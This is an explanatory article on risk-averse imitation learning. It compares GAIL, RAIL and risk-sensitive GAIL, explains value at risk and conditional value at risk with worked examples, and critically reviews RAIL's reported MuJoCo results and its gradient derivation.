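# Risk-averse imitation learning, and how it compares with reward-augmented and safety-constrained policy learning

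## Imitation learning, trajectory costs and tail risk

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying demonstrations. An expert, either a person or a trained program, performs the task, and the system learns from the record without receiving a score for its own performance. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, where demonstrating a grasp is simple but designing a reward that produces one can be difficult. Researchers have also applied imitation learning to self-driving cars, helicopter flight and games.

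Most imitation learning research judges an imitator by its average performance. An imitator can have a good average and still fail badly more often than the expert did, and in surgery or driving those rare failures may matter most. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, an algorithm that penalises the highest-cost runs during training. Other researchers try to make imitators safer by adding a hand-written reward or penalty, or by limiting a separate safety cost.

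### States, actions and the cost of a run

These methods all usually model the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, such as a car's position and speed, and takes an action a, such as setting the steering angle. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, and lower is better. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and π_E is the expert's policy.

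One complete run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Its trajectory cost is the sum of the costs along the way:

C(τ) = Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The same policy can produce low-cost and high-cost trajectories because the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's responses can all vary by chance. Trajectory cost therefore has a distribution, and the expected cost E[C] is its average. The imitator usually has no access to c. Researchers do know c in test environments and use it afterwards to evaluate the imitator.

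For example, a driver at a fork can take a bridge road or a safe road. The bridge road costs 10 on an ordinary trip and 110 if there is an accident, which happens with probability 0.05. The safe road always costs 16. The fork is the only state, the two roads are the actions, and each trip is a one-step trajectory. The bridge road's expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 110 = 15, which is 1 less than the safe road's, so a learner that minimises expected cost takes the bridge road.

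### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, treats the problem as supervised learning. The developer collects the expert's state-action pairs and trains a model to predict the action from the state. This requires no simulator and no further contact with the expert. However, unlike an image classifier's predictions, a policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. If a driving policy drifts towards the kerb, it sees a view that may be missing from the demonstrations because the expert never drifted.

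Errors can compound when a policy is cloned from an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its expected cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by at most T²ε. Some problems produce this quadratic growth, so a tighter bound requires further assumptions.

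*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound on the clone's expected loss. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers after its first error. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and causes loss on the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about T²ε.

In this simple model, compounding error is concentrated in a small number of very bad runs. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps per run, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only its own step. About 90% of runs contain no error and lose nothing, while the remaining 10% or so lose about 51 steps on average.

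Ross and Bagnell's team proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The developer runs the clone, asks the expert what it would do in the states the clone reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the bound becomes roughly uTε, which grows only linearly with the length of the task when u stays small. DAgger needs an expert available during training, but many applications have only a fixed set of recordings.

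Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning can avoid quadratic growth in the clone's shortfall when the expert is deterministic. They measured performance in rewards and studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The shortfall need not grow with the length of the task at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the policy class contains the expert's policy, and the complexity of the class stays under control. If each step can instead earn a reward of up to 1, the shortfall grows linearly. In their tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not rise with task length. Randomised experts are harder, and quadratic growth is unavoidable for some of them.

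Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces or angles used to control a robot. This holds even when the system is stable, so that the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations too limited to show which system the learner is in. Each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system, and no smooth, deterministic imitator can copy the expert well while staying stable in both.

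The two results are compatible because they assume different things about what a clone can learn. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the clone to reproduce the expert's exact actions with high probability. This is feasible when the clone chooses among a few buttons, but a steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree counts as a different action. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that their hard cases became easier with diffusion policies, which generate actions with a more flexible random process, and easier still when the policy committed to several actions at a time. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations cover a broad enough range of states. All of these guarantees concern expected performance, so they do not show how an imitator's losses divide between ordinary runs and disasters.

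### Inverse reinforcement learning and GAIL

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a less direct route. Instead of copying actions, it looks for a cost function that would explain them, and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version that solves

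max over c of { min over π of ( E_π[c(s, a)] − H(π) ) − E_πE[c(s, a)] }

Here E_π[c(s, a)] is the expected discounted cost of a run under π, and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The outer maximisation seeks a cost function that is low for the expert and high for every other policy. Ho and Ermon argue that, because this cost function ranks entire trajectories, the method avoids the compounding errors that come from fitting one step at a time. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since many algorithms must solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost function.

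Ho and Ermon found a shortcut through the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

Expected cost can be written in terms of the occupancy measure ρ_π as a weighted sum over all states and actions, E_π[c(s, a)] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a). Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction or penalty on the cost function, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. A learner can therefore skip the cost function and match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

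An exact match to the recorded data would be a poor goal, though. In a large environment a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs, and exact matching would forbid the imitator from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), instead minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a measure of difference that reaches zero only when they coincide. It does this by training a classifier, the discriminator D, alongside the policy:

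min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is high when a state-action pair looks like the imitator's and low when it looks like the expert's. The weight λ controls how much the objective favours randomness in the policy. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
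2. Adjust the discriminator to separate the new state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost. The update rule, trust region policy optimisation, limits how far the policy can move in one step.

The third step lowers the policy's cost by steering it towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. As the policy improves, its pairs become harder for the discriminator to distinguish from the expert's, and in the ideal case the discriminator cannot distinguish them at all. The cost term log D measures only resemblance to the expert, so a scratched bumper and a fatal collision carry the same cost if the discriminator scores them as equally unlike the demonstrations. GAIL therefore never recovers the reward that the expert was pursuing, which is why the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018)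 does not count it as full inverse reinforcement learning.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. On the harder physics-based tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the most difficult task, controlling a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, controlling a simple reaching arm. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the expert by reinforcement learning. Its formulation is still used, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it when analysing imitation among several interacting agents.

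### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

To say whether an imitator's bad runs are worse than the expert's, researchers need a number that describes the expensive end of the cost distribution. The two most common ones come from finance. For a random cost Z and a confidence level α, the value at risk is the cost that a run stays at or below with probability α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

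The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of runs, so CVaR_0.9 averages the worst 10% and CVaR_0 is the ordinary mean. Santara and colleagues use the same convention. Other papers, including *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018), use α for the size of the tail. In that paper, CVaR at α = 0.3 averages the worst 30% of runs, which is CVaR_0.7 in the convention used here.

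On the bridge road, 95% of trips cost 10, so VaR_0.9 is 10. The worst 10% of trips are half accidents and half ordinary trips, so CVaR_0.9 is ½ × 110 + ½ × 10 = 60. Every trip on the safe road costs 16, so its VaR and CVaR are both 16. The bridge road is better on average but much worse in the tail. The gap grows with α, as the bridge's CVaR rises from 20 at α = 0.5 to 110 at α = 0.95.

Many informal definitions give CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that this works for continuous distributions. When many runs share exactly the same cost, the correct definition may have to count only part of that group in the tail, as with the ordinary bridge trips above. Every bridge trip costs at least 10, so the informal definition would average all of them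 and return 15.

The same paper compares the strengths of the two measures. VaR ignores everything beyond its threshold. If a bridge accident cost 1,110 instead of 110, VaR_0.9 would remain at 10 while CVaR_0.9 would rise to 560. That sensitivity is the reason to use CVaR when disasters matter, but CVaR estimates are statistically less stable and can mislead when the data describe the tail poorly.

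CVaR is also much easier to minimise than its definition suggests. Computing it seems to require finding VaR first, and VaR shifts whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed this obstacle with the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }

where (x)⁺ equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable ν is a trial threshold. Raising it by a small amount increases the first term by that amount, and reduces the second in proportion to the share of runs that cost more than ν. The two effects balance when that share equals 1 − α, at which point ν is the value at risk. On the bridge road with α = 0.9, a threshold of 0 gives 150, a threshold of 50 gives 80, and a threshold of 110 gives 110. The minimum is at ν = 10, where the formula gives 10 + (0.05 × 100) / 0.1 = 60.

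An algorithm can therefore optimize the threshold ν and the policy together. It can also replace the expectation with an average over sampled runs, so it needs no explicit formula for the cost distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev had investment portfolios in mind, but the formula also applies to trajectory costs, and RAIL adds it to GAIL's objective.

### Why matching averages can miss the tail

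If an imitator's occupancy measure equals the expert's, the weighted-sum identity guarantees that their expected costs are equal for any cost function. It does not guarantee that their costs have the same spread, because the occupancy measure pools the steps of all runs and does not record which steps occurred in the same run.

Suppose a task has two stages, each with one action that costs 0 and one that costs 10. The expert tosses a fair coin to decide in which stage to take the action that costs 10, and takes the other action in the remaining stage, so every run costs 10. A GAIL policy that depends only on the current stage can match how often the expert takes each action in each stage by choosing between the two with equal probability every time. Without discounting, its average cost is still 10, but a quarter of its runs cost 20, so its CVaR_0.9 is 20, compared with 10 for the expert.

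The expert in this example has to remember what it did in the first stage. If an expert acts on the current state alone, the problem disappears in theory, because each occupancy measure then corresponds to exactly one policy. A perfect match would reproduce the expert's policy and its whole distribution of costs. Practical training never achieves a perfect match, and a small mismatch can greatly increase tail risk. Suppose an imitator behaves like the expert except that an extra 1% of its runs end in a failure with a cost of 100, while all other runs have zero cost. Its mean cost is then 1 higher than the expert's, and its CVaR_0.9 is 10 higher.

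Lacotte and colleagues proved a general version of this. They measured the gap between occupancy measures with the Wasserstein distance, which limits the difference in expected cost for any cost function that varies smoothly enough. When that distance is at most δ, the difference in CVaR_α can be as large as δ/(1 − α), or ten times δ at α = 0.9. This is a worst case and does not show how often trained imitators come close to it.

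The experimental evidence on that question is mixed. Santara and colleagues plotted the costs of 250 runs each for the expert and GAIL on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. GAIL's distributions had heavier tails than the expert's, and its CVaR was much higher on most of the tasks they studied. Lacotte and colleagues, using the same GAIL code, did not see such poor tail performance. They found this unsurprising because the simulators are deterministic, so the policy is the only source of randomness.

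Demonstrations can also leave out the tail before training begins. Suppose a developer records an expert crossing the bridge 20 times. With probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, the recordings contain no accident. Every recorded trip then has a cost of 10, and the bridge looks both lower-cost and safer than the alternative. With one accident in the sample, which has a probability of about 0.38, the estimated CVaR_0.9 happens to equal the true value of 60, but with two or more it rises to 110. The developer would need 59 trips to have a 95% chance of recording at least one accident. Lacotte and colleagues ran into the same problem and trained on 100 expert trajectories per task, since only the runs that fall in the tail provide information about it.

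## Risk-Averse Imitation Learning: reducing the imitator's worst outcomes

Santara and colleagues designed RAIL after finding that GAIL policies had heavier cost tails than the experts they copied. RAIL keeps GAIL's policy and discriminator and adds a penalty on the CVaR of the imitator's runs. They aimed to reduce tail risk regardless of the expert's attitude to risk, while preserving GAIL's average performance.

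### The objective

In place of the true trajectory cost, which the imitator cannot see, RAIL uses the discriminator's output, summed over a run:

C_D(τ) = Σ_t γ^t g(D(s_t, a_t))

Here g is any increasing function, so a pair costs more the less it looks like the expert's. Santara and colleagues leave g open. GAIL's own choice, the logarithm, is the natural candidate, and Lacotte and colleagues use it when they restate the method. RAIL's full objective is

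min over π and ν, max over D of { −H(π) + E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] + λ_CVaR ( ν + E_π[(C_D(τ) − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) ) }

The first three terms are GAIL's, with the entropy weight set to 1. The last term is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, where ν is the trial threshold. λ_CVaR sets the weight of this last term.

Setting λ_CVaR to zero gives GAIL exactly. Santara and colleagues add that RAIL becomes GAIL as α approaches 0, because CVaR_0 is the ordinary mean. In the formula, any threshold below the cost of every run gives ν + E[C_D] − ν = E[C_D]. If g is the logarithm, this repeats a term that GAIL already has, and the objective becomes

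−H(π) + (1 + λ_CVaR) E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))]

At α = 0, RAIL no longer treats bad runs specially, but it still gives the imitator's data extra weight. If the imitator copies the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs (1 + λ_CVaR)/(2 + λ_CVaR) instead of ½. For example, it outputs 0.6 when λ_CVaR is 0.5. This output is the same for every state-action pair, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer one pair to another. Ignoring entropy, RAIL therefore has the same ideal solution as GAIL in this case.

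### Which runs count as the worst

The discriminator measures how closely a run resembles the demonstrations, so RAIL penalises the runs that look least like the expert's. These are not necessarily the runs with the highest true cost.

Suppose an expert driver takes a side road on 5% of trips and the main road on the rest, and both roads are equally safe. An imitator copies these proportions exactly. GAIL's best discriminator then outputs 0.5 for both roads. With α = 0.9, λ_CVaR = 0.5 and a logarithmic g, RAIL gives extra weight to the worst-scoring 10% of the imitator's trips but no extra weight to any of the expert's. The best discriminator now outputs about 0.86 for the side road and 0.56 for the main road, so every side-road trip falls in the worst-scoring 10%. Training then makes the imitator take the side road less often because those trips are rare, even though they are equally safe.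 If the side road were dangerous, the same mechanism would make the imitator safer than the expert.

Lacotte and colleagues point out more generally that RAIL compares a risk-weighted version of the imitator's behaviour with the plain average of the expert's, so it ignores the expert's own tail risk. Their alternative, RS-GAIL, applies the risk weighting to both.

A run's length also affects its total. The logarithm of D is always negative, so with a logarithmic g each additional step lowers the total. A run that ends early because the robot falls can therefore land in the tail even if most of its steps looked normal. Falls end the run in three of the five tasks that Santara and colleagues used (the hopper, the walker and the humanoid), so in those tasks the discriminator's tail probably overlaps with the true one.

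Santara and colleagues switched to the simulators' true cost function for the evaluation, so their results test whether a policy that avoids unusual runs also avoids high-cost ones.

### Training step by step

RAIL repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Score each trajectory with the discriminator and estimate the CVaR term from the sample.
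3. Adjust the discriminator to increase the objective. This separates the imitator's pairs from the expert's and also raises the scores of the runs in the tail.
4. Adjust the policy to decrease the objective, using the same trust region method as GAIL.
5. Adjust the threshold ν by gradient descent.

The policy's gradient in step 4 is GAIL's gradient plus λ_CVaR times

E_π[ ∇ log P(τ|π) (C_D(τ) − ν)⁺ ] / (1 − α)

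where P(τ|π) is the probability of the run under the policy. The extra term makes the actions in a run less likely in proportion to the amount by which its cost exceeds ν. A run below the threshold adds nothing to it.

In step 5, the derivative with respect to ν is

1 − P(C_D(τ) ≥ ν) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.9, the threshold ν does not change when exactly 10% of runs lie above it. If 20% do, the derivative is −1, so ν rises by 0.01 at Santara and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01. If 5% do, ν falls by 0.005.

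The derivative never exceeds 1, so a single update lowers the threshold ν by at most 0.01. With one update per round, 500 rounds of training could lower it by at most 5. The starting value of ν could therefore matter a great deal, and the paper does not give it. If ν starts well above the cost of every run, the CVaR term has no effect on the policy or the discriminator until ν has come down.

RAIL reduces risk only in the finished policy. Step 1 still requires half-trained policies to act in the environment, where they can fail. Santara and colleagues suggest training in a simulator with real-world demonstrations, but they did not test this.

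### Results on five simulated robots

Santara and colleagues compared RAIL with GAIL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves to a target, and the other four are robots that learn to hop, run or walk. The expert runs came from trained policies that Ho and Ermon had released with their code. Both methods received 18 runs for Reacher, 240 for Humanoid and 25 for each of the other three. The researchers set the level α to 0.9 for every task and used a coarse search on each to choose λ_CVaR, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.75.

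The table gives the results from 50 runs of each policy. The costs are the simulators' rewards with the sign reversed, so most are negative, and a more negative number is better.

| Task | VaR_0.9: expert | GAIL | RAIL | CVaR_0.9: expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 7.28 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −3754.71 | −1758.19 | −3745.90 | −2674.65 | −1347.60 | −3727.94 |
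| HalfCheetah | −3431.59 | −2688.34 | −3150.31 | −3356.67 | −2220.64 | −2945.76 |
| Walker | −5402.52 | −5314.05 | −5404.00 | −2310.54 | −3359.29 | −3939.99 |
| Humanoid | −9839.79 | −2641.14 | −9252.29 | −4591.43 | −1298.80 | −4640.42 |

RAIL had a lower VaR and a lower CVaR than GAIL on every task. Its CVaR was lower than the expert's on Hopper and Walker, and about 1% lower on Humanoid. On Reacher and HalfCheetah, RAIL's CVaR was closer to the expert's than GAIL's was, but still higher than the expert's. Walker does not fit the observation that motivated RAIL, because GAIL's CVaR there was already lower than the expert's.

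Santara and colleagues call the improvement a "gain in reliability". They express each imitator's gap to the expert as a percentage of the expert's CVaR, then subtract GAIL's figure from RAIL's. The gain is 89 percentage points on Hopper, 73 on Humanoid, 61 on Reacher, 25 on Walker and 22 on HalfCheetah. These figures measure differences in cost, so a gain of 89 points does not mean that RAIL prevented 89% of GAIL's failures.

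On Reacher, GAIL's costs showed no heavy tail, yet RAIL still reduced CVaR. Santara and colleagues explain this by noting that the CVaR of a normal distribution is its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation (about 1.75 at α = 0.9). Minimising CVaR then reduces both the mean and the spread, so they recommend RAIL even where GAIL's costs have no heavy tail. But lowering the mean alone also lowers CVaR, so a fall in CVaR does not by itself show that the tail became thinner. They report average costs only as training curves, in which RAIL converged about as fast as GAIL and sometimes faster.

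### How firm the numbers are

The worst 10% of a 50-run sample contains only five runs. On Hopper, three ordinary runs at −3,755 and two early falls at −1,055 would give the expert's CVaR of about −2,675. With one fall fewer, the CVaR would have been −3,215. Chance alone can easily produce such a difference, since a policy that fails on 4% of runs will have no failures in about 13% of 50-run samples and four or more in about 14%.

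Santara and colleagues give no confidence intervals and do not report training with multiple random seeds, so readers cannot tell how much of each difference came from the method rather than from a lucky or unlucky training run. RAIL's 1% advantage over the expert on Humanoid is too small to support a conclusion. GAIL's deficits on Hopper and Humanoid are too large to come from sampling error in the evaluation, but they could still come from a bad training run.

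Ho and Ermon's earlier published GAIL results, which used the same numbers of demonstrations and training rounds, give a further reason to doubt the GAIL baseline. On Hopper, their policy earned an average reward of 3,560.85 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 3.09. On Humanoid, the average was 10,361.94 and the standard deviation was 61.28. The expert's standard deviations were much larger, at 184 on Hopper and 1,751 on Humanoid.

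In any distribution, the average of the worst tenth lies at most three standard deviations from the mean. The CVaR_0.9 of Ho and Ermon's GAIL policy, measured in costs, was therefore no worse than about −3,552 on Hopper and −10,178 on Humanoid. Santara and colleagues report much worse values for GAIL, −1,347.60 and −1,298.80, which conflict with these bounds. The HalfCheetah and Walker figures conflict in the same way, and only the Reacher figures are compatible. If the scores in the two papers are comparable, RAIL had a better tail than the original GAIL policies on Hopper but a much worse one on HalfCheetah, Walker and Humanoid.

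Variation between training runs could explain part of this. Ho and Ermon's own GAIL policies on Humanoid had standard deviations above 1,200 when trained on 80 or 160 demonstrations instead of 240, so a GAIL policy's results can vary widely. The scoring or the software may also have differed. Both teams used the same released expert for HalfCheetah. In Ho and Ermon's tests, it earned an average reward of 4,463 with a standard deviation of 106. In Santara and colleagues' tests, a tenth of its runs earned about 3,432 or less, which is a bigger difference than there should be between two samples from one policy.

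### Risk in a deterministic simulator

Lacotte and colleagues did not see GAIL's heavy tails in their own tests and objected that the MuJoCo simulators are deterministic. Deterministic simulation makes heavy tails less likely but does not rule them out, because both GAIL and its experts choose actions partly at random, and one unlucky action can make a hopping robot fall. The expert's results on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid include some very bad runs, which is why its CVaR there is much worse than its VaR.

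The objection limits what the experiments can show. If chance enters only through the policy, a developer may be able to remove most of the risk by always using the policy's average action. That would not work on an icy road, where the ice also makes the outcome unpredictable. RAIL's original tests include no comparable randomness in the environment, although the paper gives surgery and driving as its intended uses.

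### The error in the discriminator's gradient

Lacotte and colleagues also found a mathematical mistake in the gradient for step 3. In their appendix, Santara and colleagues differentiate a run's cost with respect to the cost function as though that function were a single number. For a run of length L this gives

Σ_t γ^t = (1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

The result depends only on the run's length. A discriminator has many parameters, and computing its gradient requires finding how each one affects the score of every state-action pair in the run.

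Deriving the correct gradient takes three steps. Let w be the discriminator's parameters and ν* be the threshold that minimises the CVaR formula.

1. At the minimum, a small change in ν has no first-order effect on the formula. The derivation can therefore hold ν fixed at ν*, provided that this minimum is unique.
2. The discriminator changes the scores of the imitator's runs but not their probabilities, so the derivative can move inside the expectation. The derivative of (C_D − ν*)⁺ is ∇_w C_D for a run above the threshold and zero for a run below it.
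3. By the chain rule, the derivative of a run's cost is the sum of the derivatives at its individual steps.

Together these give

∇_w CVaR_α = E_π[ 1{C_D(τ) ≥ ν*} Σ_t γ^t g′(D_w(s_t, a_t)) ∇_w D_w(s_t, a_t) ] / (1 − α)

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the formula that Lacotte and colleagues prove, converted to the convention for α used here. When g is the logarithm, g′(D) is 1/D. If a two-step run in the tail has discriminator outputs of 0.2 and 0.8, the gradients at those steps receive weights of 5 and 1.25γ. The mistaken version multiplies a single gradient by 1 + γ and does not specify the step to which that gradient belongs.

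It is unclear whether the mistake affected the published results. Santara and Naik's public code uses Theano, a library that can differentiate formulas automatically, so the code may not have relied on the written derivation. Lacotte and colleagues used a corrected gradient in their own implementation of RAIL.

Santara and colleagues published a two-page version of the paper in July 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It has the same objective and relative gains from 50 runs, and it concludes that RAIL is a better choice than GAIL where risk matters. It leaves out the absolute scores and the appendix with the gradient, and contains no correction. Neither this version nor the description of the public code addresses the critique. Lacotte and colleagues kept their objections, in nearly the same words, in the version of their own paper published in 2019.

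### A second test, with noise

Lacotte and colleagues also compared RAIL with GAIL in better-controlled experiments, which added randomness to four tasks. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Pendulum, where a motor swings a pendulum upright, the force applied sometimes differed from the one the policy chose. In Hopper and Walker, the movement stayed deterministic, but the cost of each step became random, with more noise in situations the expert seldom entered.

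They trained each method with ten random seeds and evaluated each of the last 100 policies from every training run on 300 trajectories. The table shows average costs and CVaR_0.7, the average cost of the worst 30% of trajectories, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Mean: GAIL | Mean: RAIL | CVaR_0.7: expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −296 ± 12 | −315 ± 3 | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 |
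| Pendulum | 907 ± 41 | 1150 ± 81 | 401 | 1495 ± 46 | 1527 ± 56 |
| Hopper | −5428 ± 191 | −5638 ± 220 | −5590 | −4913 ± 231 | −5141 ± 215 |
| Walker | −6542 ± 252 | −6894 ± 241 | −6440 | −5341 ± 352 | −6012 ± 215 |

RAIL had better tail results than GAIL on three of the four tasks, but their CVaR intervals did not overlap only on Walker. On Pendulum, RAIL was clearly worse on average and no better in the tail. It did not match the expert's CVaR on any task. The improvements were far smaller than in the original paper. On Hopper, RAIL's CVaR was about 5% better than GAIL's, whereas Santara and colleagues found a reduction from −1,348 with GAIL to −3,728 with RAIL.

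Lacotte and colleagues also averaged only the ten best policies from each training run. GAIL then overtook RAIL on CartPole, with a CVaR of −258 ± 8 compared with −229 ± 32, while RAIL stayed ahead on Walker. This measure is less relevant in practice, because choosing the best policies requires the true cost function.

Even the Walker result has more than one possible explanation. Lacotte and colleagues gave the CVaR term a weight of only 0.05 on the two MuJoCo tasks, which makes a run in the worst 30% count about 17% more than other runs. RAIL also improved the average on Walker, and its training schedule differed, starting with 100 rounds of ordinary GAIL. The noise also favours the method, because costs on Hopper and Walker are steadier in familiar situations, so a policy that avoids unfamiliar ones tends to have steadier results. The test does not show how RAIL performs when danger arises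 in situations that the expert often entered.

### Why CVaR gradients waste most of their samples

Like all methods that follow the gradient of CVaR, RAIL has very little data from which to learn about the tail. Only runs above the threshold contribute to the CVaR term in its policy step, so that term uses one run in ten at α = 0.9 and one in 100 at α = 0.99. RAIL can still learn from the other runs through its GAIL terms.

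Santara and colleagues reused Ho and Ermon's settings, under which each round collects 50,000 state-action pairs. A full-length run in the walking tasks has 1,000 steps, so a round contains about 50 such runs, about five of them in the tail. Collecting 50 tail runs per round would take ten times as much simulation.

Lacotte and colleagues worked around the problem by using a milder tail, the worst 30% of outcomes, collecting 100 runs per round, and starting from a policy already trained with GAIL. This start helps keep the policy from getting stuck in a poor local solution. On Hopper and Walker, good results also required the trust region method. A simpler policy gradient did not work well, and the researchers suspected its estimates were too noisy.

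*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further consequences for reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The first is "blindness to success", a term from Greenberg et al. (2022). If a policy finds a safe route by chance, that run falls outside the tail, so the gradient does not make the route more likely.

The gradient can also vanish. Suppose an untrained policy in a maze usually wanders until the time limit, at a cost of 100. If more than 10% of runs end this way, VaR_0.9 is 100 and no run exceeds it. Every term (C − ν)⁺ is then zero, so the policy receives no guidance when it is performing worst. RAIL should be less prone to this because the discriminator's scores vary continuously, which makes exact ties between runs unlikely.

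Luo and Delage also review earlier remedies, each with a drawback. Greenberg and colleagues sample more high-risk situations, which requires some control over the environment's randomness. Another method mixes an ordinary policy with a cautious one, and works best when the two would usually choose the same action. Kim and Min (2024) train a predictor of whether a run will end in the tail and use it to reweight the reward at each step. Mead and colleagues (2025) cap the total reward of good runs, so every run can contribute but reward above the cap adds nothing.

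### Learning from quantiles as well

Luo and Delage's own remedy uses the fact that CVaR is an average of VaRs. In costs,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ from α to 1 of VaR_β(Z) dβ

Their objective is a weighted sum of the two sides of this equation, with weight 1 − ω on CVaR and ω on the average of VaRs. Since the two sides are equal, the goal is the same for any ω. The weighting helps with estimation, because an algorithm can learn about VaR one step at a time, from all the runs.

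The algorithm trains a value function v(s, β), which estimates the cost that the rest of a run from state s will stay at or below with probability β. Every step of every run provides data for this estimate. Expressed in costs, the VaR part of the policy update works as follows:

1. For each run, draw a level β at random from the tail and take v(s₀, β) as the run's target cost.
2. After each step, subtract the cost just incurred from the target and adjust for discounting. Then find the level β at which the new state's estimate equals what remains.
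3. Make an action more likely if it led to a lower chance of exceeding the target than the estimate had predicted, and less likely if it led to a higher one.

Suppose the target is 60, there is no discounting and the next step costs 10, leaving 50 for the rest of the run. If 95% of continuations from the new state cost 50 or less, the new level is 0.95. A successful run now affects the policy, because the algorithm can also learn from its steps which actions help keep costs below the target. The algorithm adds this gradient to the usual CVaR gradient, in proportions set by ω.

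Luo and Delage compared the method with several others on three tasks, using ten random seeds and only 20 runs per policy update. They modified each task so that a cautious policy would be easy to recognise. In the maze, the shortest route passes through a cell whose reward is extremely variable, and a longer route avoids it. At α = 0.9, the ordinary CVaR gradient method failed to learn a reasonable policy because of the vanishing gradient. Return capping earned high rewards, but with some seeds it did not settle on the longer route. The combined method quickly and consistently learned to take that route.

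The other two tasks used α = 0.8. In a simulated moon landing, landing on the right half of the ground brought a large random reward or penalty. Only the combined method landed on the left nearly every time, and it also had the best CVaR. In a pendulum-balancing task, the ordinary CVaR gradient avoided the noisy region but learned slowly, while the combined method earned high reward while still avoiding risk.

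Luo and Delage left out HalfCheetah, which was in RAIL's original evaluation, and Ant, a four-legged robot. They had seen policies in these environments earn high rewards while wandering near the starting point, which made it hard to define cautious behaviour.

They also have no proof that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. Reducing ω to zero during training avoids this problem, because the algorithm then becomes an ordinary CVaR method, with the same convergence properties. Like RAIL, the algorithm uses a policy that depends only on the current state, although the best policy for CVaR generally also depends on the costs so far.

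Luo and Delage did not test the method on imitation. In RAIL the costs come from a discriminator that changes in every round, so estimates of their quantiles would go out of date during training. GAIL's estimates of average future cost have the same problem, but extreme quantiles are harder to estimate than averages.

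## Matching the expert's tail risk: risk-sensitive GAIL

RAIL penalises the imitator's tail in the same way whether the expert was cautious or reckless. Lacotte and colleagues instead use the expert's own tail as the standard. In their method, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), the imitator should have the lowest possible expected cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the expert's:

min over π of E[C^π], subject to CVaR_α(C^π) ≤ CVaR_α(C^πE)

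Here C^π is the cost of a run of policy π under the expert's own cost function.

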